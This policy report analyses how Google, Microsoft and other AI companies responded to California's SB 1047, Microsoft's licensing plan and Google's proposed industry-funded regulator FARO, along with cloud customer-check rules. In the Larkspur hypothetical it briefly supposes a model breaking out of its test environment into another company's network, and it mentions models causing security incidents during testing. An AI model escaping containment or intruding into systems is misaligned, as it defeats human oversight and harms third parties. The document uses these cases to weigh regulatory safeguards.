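| Nobody can certify a model that does not exist yet | Safety determination before training | Development of Gemini | Removed in June |
| Officers could face criminal charges | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Development of Gemini | Removed in August |
| A new regulator would have vague and sweeping powers | Frontier Model Division | Development of Gemini | Abolished; an existing agency and a new board took over some of its work |
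| Developers would answer for what others do with their models | Duties covering derivatives | Gemini on Google Cloud; Gemma, Google's open-weight models | Narrowed to reasonable care, with some exclusions |
| Developers would have to build in a kill switch | Full shutdown | Every product containing Gemini | Narrowed to copies the developer controls |
| Incident reports are vague and unworkable for open models | Reports within 72 hours | Gemini and products built on it | Kept, for the developer's own copies |
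| Customer checks are intrusive | Duties of cluster operators | Google Cloud | Kept, with narrower wording |
| Size is a poor measure of risk | Computing threshold | All uses of the largest models | Kept, with a cost condition added |
| The federal government should set the rules | The whole bill | All | Not met |

Legislators removed the provisions that affected Google only as a developer, and kept most of those that affected its cloud business and its products. In the formula from the previous section, the amendments reduced C, the cost of compliance, more than the possible losses in other lines of business. This would be a reason for Google to keep opposing the bill after August, and it did. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, published after the Assembly's vote on 28 August, still lists Google, OpenAI and Meta as opponents, and attributes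 their opposition to a shared preference for federal rules. However, OpenAI had no cloud business to protect, so a company did not need Google's range of products to stay opposed.

The coalition stayed opposed too. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators after the amendments, maintained that no amount of fine-tuning could repair the bill. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other associations asked Newsom for a veto, complaining in the opening paragraph of "industry-killing" customer checks. In their quotation, the check was whether a cloud customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but legislators had changed that word to "train" in June. This narrowed the check considerably, because a great many companies deploy frontier models and very few train them.

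The September letter makes a stronger argument about derivatives. The coalition asked how the original developer could guarantee against a third party fine-tuning its model on data about weapons. The bill required care, not a guarantee. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's work had not caused or materially enabled. But the developer's protocol did have to address what outsiders might do to the model, and a court would have decided years later whether the precautions were reasonable.

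Read literally, the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap tampering that most worried opponents. The June version had no such condition, so this may have been a drafting mistake.

These letters are weak evidence of Google's own position. The coalition's members included associations of advertisers and of land title companies, and by June the list of opponents also included the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for suppliers of roadwork barriers. Neither Google nor Microsoft is on that list, which the Assembly's privacy committee printed with its analysis. But both companies wrote to lawmakers themselves, so the list understates their involvement.

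### What is known of Microsoft

The Markup reports that Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter and, like Google and Meta, wrote little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. The Markup doesn't quote the letter, and no public copy has turned up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that in 2022 he had seen a breach of OpenAI's safety rules in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly.

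The bill would have treated Microsoft differently from Google. It placed a developer's duties on whoever trained the model, so OpenAI would have carried them for the models in Copilot. Microsoft would have become a developer only if it trained a covered model itself or spent heavily on fine-tuning someone else's. For most purposes, it would have been a cluster operator through Azure.

The fullest statement from Microsoft's side came from a trade association. BSA (2024), the main lobby for business software companies, wrote to the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 June, and the committee recorded its position as "oppose unless amended", which is milder than the coalition's. A footnote lists BSA's members at the time, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere (a Canadian company that mainly sells its own models), but not Google. BSA therefore represented pure developers as well as a diversified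 firm, so its letter is weak evidence of what Microsoft itself wanted.

BSA's main complaint was that the bill regulated a technology rather than its risky uses. It observed that the same model might support a hospital or suggest a recipe. It also argued that SB 1047 "blurs" the roles of developers and deployers by requiring developers to foresee what other companies would do with versions of their models, when deployers usually know the context better. This argument is slightly surprising from an association whose members are mostly deployers, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Zoom, because it moves responsibility towards them. But BSA proposed no binding duty on deployers. It recommended that the bill "encourage" companies to adopt good practices.

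BSA made some good detailed points. It warned that a yearly certificate explaining how a safety protocol might fail could serve as instructions for attackers, and that 72 hours is often too short to understand an incident. It was less careful in comparing the bill with Europe's rules, describing the EU's computing threshold as similar to California's, although the EU's is ten times lower. But it was right that California's bill required more than the EU's rules for the models it covered.

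BSA did not object to the customer checks, although its members included Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, which all rent out computing power. The coalition's letters support the prediction that diversified firms will resist duties on cloud hosts, but BSA's position does not.

On 1 November 2024, after the bill had failed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, published a joint statement on AI regulation with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of an investment firm that backs many AI start-ups. The firm had written to Wiener on 2 August that his bill would hinder innovation and create unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). In the joint statement, the four men argued that governments should regulate AI only where the benefits outweigh the costs, and should concentrate on people who misuse the technology. This was a marked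 change of emphasis for Microsoft, which had asked for federal licences for the most capable models a year and a half earlier, but it does not prove that the company had wanted SB 1047 to fail.

### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Like Google, Meta is a diversified firm that earns most of its money from advertising, but it had a special reason to object to the bill. It gave away its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024. Rob Sherman, a senior privacy executive at Meta, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would hold back AI development in the state and make developers less willing to release open models, according to The Markup. The limits on the shutdown duty partly addressed this concern, but the duty to take care over derivatives remained, and Meta could never know who was modifying Llama.

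OpenAI opposed the bill a few days after the August amendments, in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August and signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (OpenAI, 2024). It argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security and should be left to federal agencies with the relevant expertise, and that the country would be less safe if states competed with those agencies for scarce specialists. It endorsed three bills in Congress, including one to establish the federal AI Safety Institute in law, and suggested that states deal with deepfakes, bias in hiring and the building of data centres. The letter contains almost nothing about what SB 1047 required.

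In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, for instance by abolishing the Frontier Model Division, and they did so. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs". He did not endorse the bill, but Anthropic was the only one of these companies to lean in its favour.

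### The reply from supporters, and the veto

Supporters answered that the companies had already promised most of what the bill required. The Assembly's privacy committee wrote that the risk assessments matched procedures developers "already claim to implement", and insisted that the bill was not a licensing scheme. In his office's press release *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener said that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision and had repeatedly committed itself to testing of this kind. The commitments that leading developers had made to the White House and at international summits were all voluntary. Wiener wanted to make them law because, he said, nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face.

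The reply is convincing about testing but weaker about the rest of the bill, because a company that promises to test its models has not agreed to pay damages if the tests miss something. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047, told The Markup that liability "is alien to tech" and thought it was the real source of the opposition.

Opponents also said that the bill would hurt small companies, but its text doesn't support this, at least for direct duties. The blogger thezvi read the whole bill and concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that it imposed no requirements on anyone who spent less than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one, unless they rented out a very large cluster. Start-ups might still have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped releasing Llama, but the veto left that prediction untested.

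The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asks for a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, dismisses the harms the bill addressed as theoretical and argues for laws that hold people who misuse AI directly responsible. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024) reported broad opposition from the largest technology companies in the last week of August. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

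Newsom's reasons only partly matched the industry's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. The coalition and BSA had both made versions of these arguments. But Newsom rejected the one argument that Google, Meta and OpenAI shared, that the matter belonged to Washington. He wrote that California might well need its own rules if Congress failed to act, provided that evidence supported them, and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe first. SB 53 followed a year later.

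Both diversified firms and a pure developer, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047, so a company did not need a large search or cloud business to oppose it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two pure developers, reached different conclusions about the bill on the same day. Both relied mainly on model sales for revenue, so their disagreement must have come from something else. Google's other businesses gave it additional reasons to oppose the bill, especially the shutdown duty and the customer checks, but only one phrase of its letter is public, so nobody can tell whether it acted on them.

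## The regulators that Microsoft and Google have proposed

Neither company's letter on SB 1047 is public, but both have described the regulator they would accept. In 2023 Microsoft asked Congress for a body that would license the developers of the most powerful models and the data centres that run them. Google reportedly argued against a new AI regulator that same year, then in June 2026 proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that AI companies would pay for and a federal agency would oversee. Instead of needing permission, as under Microsoft's plan, a developer would promise to follow its own safety rules, and an auditor would check afterwards whether it had.

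### Microsoft's licences, 2023

On 25 May 2023 Microsoft published a five-point blueprint, *Governing AI*, which called for a new government agency to regulate the most capable models. Smith, the company's president, presented its main ideas to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), he backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) that would have set up an independent oversight body and required licences for high-risk AI.

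Smith divided AI into three layers and wanted different rules for each. He thought existing law mostly covered applications such as chatbots. For example, a bank may not discriminate against mortgage applicants whether or not it uses AI to assess them. He also thought most of the underlying models, such as those that only translate text, needed no new law. He wanted licences only for a small class of "highly capable" models and the data centres that ran them.

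He gave no computing threshold for that class in the testimony. He described it only as models that learn from internet-scale data, do many kinds of task well and behave in ways that are hard to predict, so a company could not have told whether its next model would need a licence.

A licensed developer might have to notify the regulator before a large training run. Before release, experts inside and outside the company would test the model, and the developer would look for dangerous or unexpected abilities. The developer might also have to monitor the model after release, while the oversight body carried out audits. Smith presented nearly all of these as things a licensing regime "may require". He said more about what developers should tell the regulator than about what they should publish, apart from labels on AI-made images and video.

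It is not entirely clear who could have stopped a release. Smith wanted to license developers, as a state licenses drivers without approving each journey. But he also wrote that the rules might include controls on releasing particular models, depending on the risk. A regulator with both powers could have kept an unsafe company out of the business or held back a single model. Smith did not specify in his testimony what test result would have led to either.

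The "safety brakes" were for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or traffic system. Smith compared them to the brake that catches a falling lift when its cable breaks. Regulators would decide which systems needed a brake, starting with those that act on large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, work at least partly on their own and could do great damage if they failed. The developer would build in an off switch, and the deployer would test it regularly and prove that it worked. The system could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator could shut it down if that switch failed.

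To get a licence, a data centre operator would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and to check its customers. Microsoft was proposing a rule for its own cloud business, which is evidence against the prediction that a diversified firm will resist duties on cloud hosts. The standards might also have raised smaller rivals' costs. Smith anticipated that charge, at least about licences in general. He told GeekWire on the day of the hearing that a regime open to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards", and that he did not want licences to slow innovation. He did not explain how to avoid either result, and an expensive licence tends to produce both.

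### Whether Microsoft still wants licences

Smith's joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz's founders in November 2024 was much less supportive of regulation, but events in June 2026 revived the subject. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. A few weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to its GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted. By the second week of July, both companies' models were on general sale or about to be.

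Smith told Nolan that the government had been right to act on an urgent risk, but that export control was the only tool it had. "What we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules," he said, adding that businesses cannot plan without rules. He thought frontier models needed to be assessed before release, and that the government should have a light touch but enough power to do what was necessary. He complained about the lack of published criteria but did not ask for licences, which the executive order of June 2026 had deliberately avoided.

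Microsoft has a particular reason to care about this because it sells other companies' models. When a developer has to withdraw a model overnight, every customer who uses it through a cloud platform loses it too. Smith said that foreign customers will not buy American services unless they are confident of continuous supply. In the earlier formula, a clear rule could raise d for the cloud business even if it added something to C, the cost of compliance.

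His requests grew stronger in the autumn. On 23 September he told Bloomberg that he supported bringing in independent evaluators of AI safety, according to Sina's *微软总裁布拉德·史密斯支持独立评估AI安全，还要确保系统处于人类控制之下* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, summarised his October interview with the BBC as three measures. One was an emergency brake for AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, available to both the companies that run the models and the cloud providers hosting them. Another was a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. The third, which Smith called the biggest, concerned whether government evaluators should approve frontier models before release, as inspectors already do for milk and passenger aircraft. He said voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough.

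A few days later, on the eve of a summit in Dublin, Smith asked for "real and effective safety standards" (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The article links the pressure for regulation to security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused during testing.

Microsoft has stopped using the word "licence" in its main public statements on the subject, but it has returned to something close to the idea. A rule that no frontier model may go on sale until a government evaluator approves it is licensing in the ordinary sense. It would be stricter than the 2023 plan in one way, because evaluators would approve each model and not only the company that made it. In other ways Microsoft now asks for less. Smith raised approval as a question for governments to work out, named no threshold and no American agency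 to do the work, and did not repeat the requests for notice of training runs and licensed data centres. He thought Britain should lead because he considers its AI Security Institute the best in the world at testing models.

### FARO, step by step

Google started from the opposite position. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. Google reportedly replied that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own fields, with technical advice from a standards body, and that no separate AI department was needed. It still prefers existing law for everyday applications but has dropped that view for frontier models.

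The idea of an industry-funded regulator predates Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which appeared on 25 June. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls proposing one in April, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Google lists FINRA among its precedents, alongside the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid, the bar associations and the American Medical Association, a somewhat odd choice since it does not license doctors.

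A company would join FARO if it had developed a frontier model. Google thinks computing power is a poor measure of danger, but it accepts a threshold of 10^26 operations as a first test, the same figure as in SB 1047. The government's standards institute or FARO would "promptly" replace that threshold with a test of whether a model can give real help with cyberattacks or expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

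Google's plan would not require a developer to notify anyone before training begins. The developer would publish a safety framework that sets out levels of risk and the precautions for each, how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, what it will do in an emergency and who inside the company is responsible. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, already has such a framework, and Google says most other frontier developers do too.

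Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards of testing. It would also give the government early access to any model that advanced the state of the art in an area sensitive for national security, as the June executive order asks. Once a year, an independent auditor hired by the developer would carry out a procedural audit based on a set list of documents, such as model cards (short published descriptions of a model and its tests). The developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to FARO in confidence. Audits of the models themselves might follow once FARO had agreed technical standards, but Google gives no date for these audits.

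FARO's board would include industry representatives and independent directors, in proportions Google doesn't specify. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. FARO would not answer to Congress for its budget, and it could pay market salaries.

Google is vague about how much of this would be compulsory. The paper describes the bodies FARO is modelled on as enforcing "binding rules on their members", and it makes membership depend on having built a frontier model, which sounds compulsory. But in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, the post launching the paper, Google's president of global affairs calls the audits "voluntary" (Walker, 2026), and the paper says labs "could" hire auditors. If a company can decline an audit, the rest of the plan, apart from the attestation, is close to what the largest developers already do.

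| | Microsoft, 2023 | Google, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "highly capable" models, with no numerical threshold; operators of the data centres that run them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations at first, then of models with dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or weapons |
| Before training | Possible notice of large training runs | No notice |
| Before release | Tests by internal and external experts, and a risk assessment | The developer attests that it followed its own framework; early government access to some models |
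| Who checks | An independent oversight body, through audits | An auditor the developer hires, once a year, from documents |
| Who can stop a release | The regulator, by refusing a licence or limiting deployment | Nobody, expressly |
| What is published | Labels on AI-made content; little else specified | Safety frameworks and model information; audit reports stay confidential |
| Duties on data centres | Licences, security standards and a second safety brake | None |
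| Recognition abroad | A model judged safe in one country would qualify in others | The same, through agreements between governments |

FARO fits the prediction that a diversified firm will accept procedural duties that apply to a few developers. It would put no duty on Google Cloud and would add little to Google's obligations as a developer, since DeepMind has already written its framework. Both companies want other countries to accept an American approval, as the prediction about uniform rules implies, but that prediction implies much the same for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's 2023 plan fits the predictions badly, because it was open-ended, covered cloud providers, and came from the company with more cloud revenue at stake.

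### An imagined release under FARO

Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, trains its first frontier model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model turns out to be able to coach a beginner through growing a dangerous virus.

FARO knows nothing about the model while it is training. Read literally, the plan makes Larkspur a member only once it has developed a frontier model, so a newcomer would have no duties before then. The finished model took three times the threshold amount of computing, so Larkspur joins. If better data had let Larkspur reach the same ability with 8 × 10^25 operations, the model would have been outside the scheme until somebody replaced the computing threshold with a test of abilities.

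Larkspur publishes its framework, which says that a model able to give expert help with biological weapons needs strong filters and tight security. Its staff then test the model. If they find that it can give such help, Larkspur has to add the filters or sign a false attestation. FARO would be most useful here, because a manager under pressure to launch would have to lie to a regulator to skip the filters.

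But the testers may miss the ability, perhaps because they ask the model clumsy questions or run out of time. Larkspur then truthfully attests that it has followed its framework, and the model goes on sale. The same thing happens if the framework sets the threshold for danger too high to cover coaching a beginner. FARO could object that the standards were not "appropriate", but it would have no technical standards to cite in its first years.

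Government officials with early access to the model might find the ability that Larkspur missed, but they would get that access only if the model is advanced enough to qualify and Larkspur agrees to hand it over. They could then ask Larkspur to wait. If it refused, FARO would have no stated power to help them, and they would be left with the export controls that Smith complained about.

Suppose the audit comes ten months after launch. The auditor reads the documents on Larkspur's list and compares them with the framework. This would reveal a missing test, but a badly run test might look much like a good one. If the auditor does find a gap, Larkspur can repair it before the report is final, and the public never learns of the gap. By then, Larkspur may also have released several updates without attesting to them because it did not consider them "materially new".

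Larkspur's own staff also use the model for their work before its release. The attestation is tied to release, so the only protections at this stage are those in Larkspur's framework, which mainly guard against theft. A model that broke out of its test environment and into another company's network would cause harm before FARO's main check.

Microsoft's 2023 plan would have given the regulator more chances to catch Larkspur's model. The regulator might have known about the training run, and outside experts would have run their own tests, which matters most when the company's testers have missed something. The plan would not have helped if the outside experts were no better at testing, since a regulator cannot refuse a licence because of a danger nobody has found. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that there is "no settled science" of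 measuring frontier models, and that a certificate means less once the system changes. Any plan that depends on tests before release, including Smith's sign-off, has these weaknesses.

### Capture by the members

FARO's members would pay for it, sit on its board and supply much of its knowledge. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To counter this conflict of interest, FINRA gives public governors a majority on its board, currently 12 seats to the industry's 10. The article still warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board slowly moves away from the public's priorities.

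Thomas favours this kind of regulator and thinks the risk of capture depends on its design. He argues that independent members should outnumber industry members by two or three, and that all the developers together should elect the industry members, so that no company is guaranteed a seat. The supervising agency should decide who has to join, because existing members would be tempted to set the criteria in their own favour. The agency should also be able to require the private body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and to write the rule itself if the body's draft is inadequate. He adds that competitors may police each other, since any standard costs some firms more than others and some firm will always gain when it is enforced. This would be a useful result of Salop and Scheffman's effect, but the same motive could lead members to favour standards that hurt a rival without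 making anyone safer.

Google's paper includes none of these safeguards and proposes only a "combination" of directors. A board with seven company seats and two independent ones would meet that description, as would a board with two company seats and seven independent ones. Google may have left the balance open to attract support, but the objection depends on that balance.

Who pays for the regulator also matters to a company with a cloud business. Google proposes industry funding but doesn't say how members would divide the cost. Thomas proposes collecting the money from companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so that no developer has much influence over the budget. Google Cloud and Azure would be among the largest collectors. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, proposing that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment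 but contribute no money to the writing of standards.

Another worry is that Google would choose the subjects as well as the rules. Gregory Gondwe argues in Tech Policy Press that the company is helping to define "what counts as an AI problem". FARO would deal with weapons and cyberattacks and leave jobs, privacy and children's safety to other laws. Google makes proposals on those other subjects in the same paper, but a body focused on the dangers that companies and security agencies fear may struggle to win the trust of people who mainly fear losing their jobs.

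### Attestation without a power to block

Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of all the current proposals. They broadly agree that models should meet some standard before release, but they do not specify who checks or what happens to a developer that fails. He would require every model, including those a developer uses only internally, to pass a set of safety tests. A developer that disagreed with the result could go through a settlement process and then appeal to the board, the supervising agency and a federal court.

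Google could reply that a private body may not be allowed to do this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, illustrates the problem with FINRA, which can expel a broker and so more or less put it out of business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a member by a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Congress cannot give a private organisation coercive power without government oversight. A FARO that could keep a model off the market, perhaps at a cost of billions of dollars, would raise the same objection.

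This is a good reason not to give FARO the final decision on a release, but it only weakly supports giving that decision to no one. The supervising agency, which is part of the government, could hold the power to block releases while FARO tested models and made recommendations. The Cato analysis suggests roughly that division, with private experts testing and auditing and a public agency able to suspend a release or review the decision quickly. Google mentions the agency's "ultimate veto" in describing how existing bodies work, but that veto applies to the private regulator's decisions. If FARO can't hold back a model, the agency has no decision to review.

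Thomas notes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a supervising agency will follow the party in power. He wants FARO's board members to serve staggered terms of more than four years and to be removable only by the board. A company like Google, with antitrust cases and government contracts, would have more reason than most to want that independence from the president, but this is only a guess at its motives, because its paper does not mention the point.

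### Confidential reports

Google argues that audit reports should stay confidential to prevent misuse of security findings and to protect intellectual property. The security reason is serious because a report explaining how a tester got past a model's defences would help an attacker. BSA raised the same concern about SB 1047's compliance certificates. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

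That does not justify withholding everything. A summary could give the auditor's name, the parts of the framework that the company failed to follow and whether it had corrected those failures, without describing any attacks. SB 1047 would have made developers publish their audit reports with sensitive material removed, whereas Google's plan leaves the public with only the developer's account of its safety work.

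Critics have also long accused bodies of this kind of secrecy. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an article in the same publication a year earlier that attacked FINRA and similar organizations as opaque private bodies doing the government's work. The 2026 article still supports such a body for AI, on the grounds that ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow for the technology.

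### Expertise and speed

The best argument for FARO is that the government struggles to hire the people it would need. Thomas puts the going rate for a very good AI engineer at $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. An industry levy could easily cover that. If FARO hired 200 such engineers, their pay would total $200 million, about half a day of Alphabet's operating profit. Google adds that FARO's staff could hold security clearances, and that one body could spread knowledge companies now keep to themselves.

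Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom to hire and the same source of income. Thomas concedes this but says Congress has never done so, whereas it has several times set up private regulators with these features, in finance, electricity and horse racing.

A private regulator may not stay fast. The Cato analysis describes how Congress in 1934 left the stock exchanges to regulate themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. As SEC chairman, William O. Douglas compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress required the SEC to approve or review many more of the exchanges' rules and let it change them directly. FINRA inherited a system in which the private body does much of the daily work and the government decides more and more of the substance. Some of this was justified, according to the analysis.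 But each layer of approval slows down a private body that was chosen for its speed.

To slow that process, the Cato analysis proposes several small regulators instead of one. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks to the health department, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, set the thresholds for all of them. This arrangement would suit a model built for one purpose, but a general-purpose model such as Gemini would have to satisfy every body, which could take longer than dealing with a single one. Thomas prefers one regulator, supervised by an enlarged CAISI, and objects to all three of Google's candidates. He thinks the Energy Department would treat every question as an energy question, Treasury is too far removed from the technology, and Commerce favors industry,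 though he would still house the supervisor at Commerce.

### The proposal in Washington

The idea of a FINRA for AI drew unexpected support. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser and generally dislikes anything like a licence, thought it better than direct government regulation. By then the administration was considering a similar body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up the plan, under which the SEC would supervise the body.

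Officials circulated a draft executive order to create the regulator, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it went no further. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. According to 杨, in *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*, the group first met on 16 October and has 120 days to work, so its term ends in February 2027. Its committees cover incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and enforcement and liability. Google's paper is least detailed on these subjects, and Microsoft's requests are most specific on them.

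## Duties on cloud hosts and on products built with models

Microsoft's 2023 plan would have put duties on data centres, while Google's FARO would put none on them, although both companies rent out data centres on an enormous scale. Both also build models into products that schools, banks and hospitals use. A rule that hardly affects them as developers can therefore still cost them money if it makes cloud hosts responsible for their customers, or makes those who sell or use a product responsible for the model inside it.

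### What a cloud host rents out

Google Cloud and Azure rent out chips, and customers install their own software on them to train or run whatever model they like. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service. The host knows how many machines a customer is using and who pays the bill, but normally not what the machines are computing.

Both companies also sell access to models that they run themselves. Customers send in text, get an answer and pay by the amount of text. Some of these models belong to the host, such as Google's Gemini, and others come from outside developers, such as Anthropic's Claude, which both companies offer.

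Politicians in Washington worry mostly about rented chips. American export controls stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but Chinese users can still rent them through Amazon, Azure or Google Cloud, according to *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*, a press release from the House Select Committee on China for a bill on the subject.

### Checking one customer

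The most detailed American plan for customer checks is the Commerce Department's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed on 29 January 2024. It combined two presidential orders. Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, and President Joe Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023.

Suppose the proposed rule had taken effect and a fictional Norwegian company, Fjellvik, wanted to rent chips from Azure to train a large model.

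1. Before opening the account, Azure asks for Fjellvik's name, main address, country of incorporation, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and for the places from which it will use the service. It also asks who the owners are, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it, and collects the same details about them. It records the internet address and time of each visit to the account.

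2. Azure works out whether Fjellvik and its owners are American. If they all were, the rule would require nothing more.

3. Because they are not, Azure checks their identities, using documents or other methods, until it reasonably believes that it knows who they are. If it cannot, it follows its own written procedures for refusing the account, restricting it or closing it.

4. Fjellvik has to tell Azure about any new owner. Azure rechecks the information from time to time and keeps its records for two years after the account closes or Fjellvik last uses it.

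5. When Fjellvik rents the chips for its training run, Azure has 15 days to report it to the Commerce Department. The report gives Fjellvik's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, how Fjellvik protects the finished model against theft, and any such thefts in the past four years.

6. Once a year, Azure certifies its programme to the department. It has to state how many foreign customers it has failed to verify and what tools it uses to detect large training runs.

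Azure could not have avoided the fifth step by deliberately avoiding the facts, because the department's definition of "knowledge" covered that. The civil penalty for a violation could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. On a training contract worth $100 million, the maximum would be $200 million, compared with $10 million for a related series of violations under SB 1047. Someone who broke the rule wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

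The department did not say how large a model had to be before a host must report it, and planned to publish the technical conditions later. It also decided that a foreign subsidiary of an American host would not count as an American provider. Customers who rented from a European subsidiary might therefore have avoided the checks, unless the department treated the subsidiary as a foreign reseller, which had to run the same checks.

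### The objections, and what became of the rule

Eleven associations objected on 29 April 2024 in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). Among them were the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and SIIA, both of which later opposed SB 1047. The associations argued that a criminal who rents a server to attack someone will give a false name, and cited a federal advisory committee that had reached much the same conclusion. This argument is convincing for small accounts opened with stolen credit cards, but less so for training runs, because a customer who rents tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips for months leaves a trail that is harder to fake.

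The associations' objection to the reports on training was stronger. A host does not normally know how its customer trains a model or guards it against theft, so the rule would have required it to report facts that only the customer had. Azure could have demanded these facts in its contract, but could not easily have checked the answers. The associations also feared that European customers would see American hosts as collecting personal data for the police, and would leave. In the formula from earlier in this report, that loss of customers is a negative d on the whole cloud business.

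They also raised a legal problem. The Stored Communications Act stops hosts from handing over customer records without legal process, so a host might break it by obeying another law. In its press release, the House committee also complained that legal risk dissuades hosts from giving the government customer records. A well-drafted duty could therefore help hosts by making clear when disclosure is lawful.

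Microsoft filed its own comments on the same day. Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company wanted the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". BSA asked the department to exclude ready-made platforms and software, which would have kept products such as Microsoft 365 out of the rule. It also suggested that the department deal with hackers and AI separately.

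The Commerce Department's rule stalled after the change of president. Biden's order, the basis for the reports on training runs, was revoked in January 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The basis for the identity checks survived because it was Trump's own 2021 order. But the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

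Congress has since taken a different route with the Remote Access Security Act. The Commerce Department does not count renting out cloud computing as an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the department require a licence for using a controlled chip remotely, just as it can for shipping one. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but did not pass the Senate. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a tougher policy towards China, backed the new bill in June and argued that closing the gap also means making cloud providers check their customers.

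### Why Microsoft had asked for checks itself

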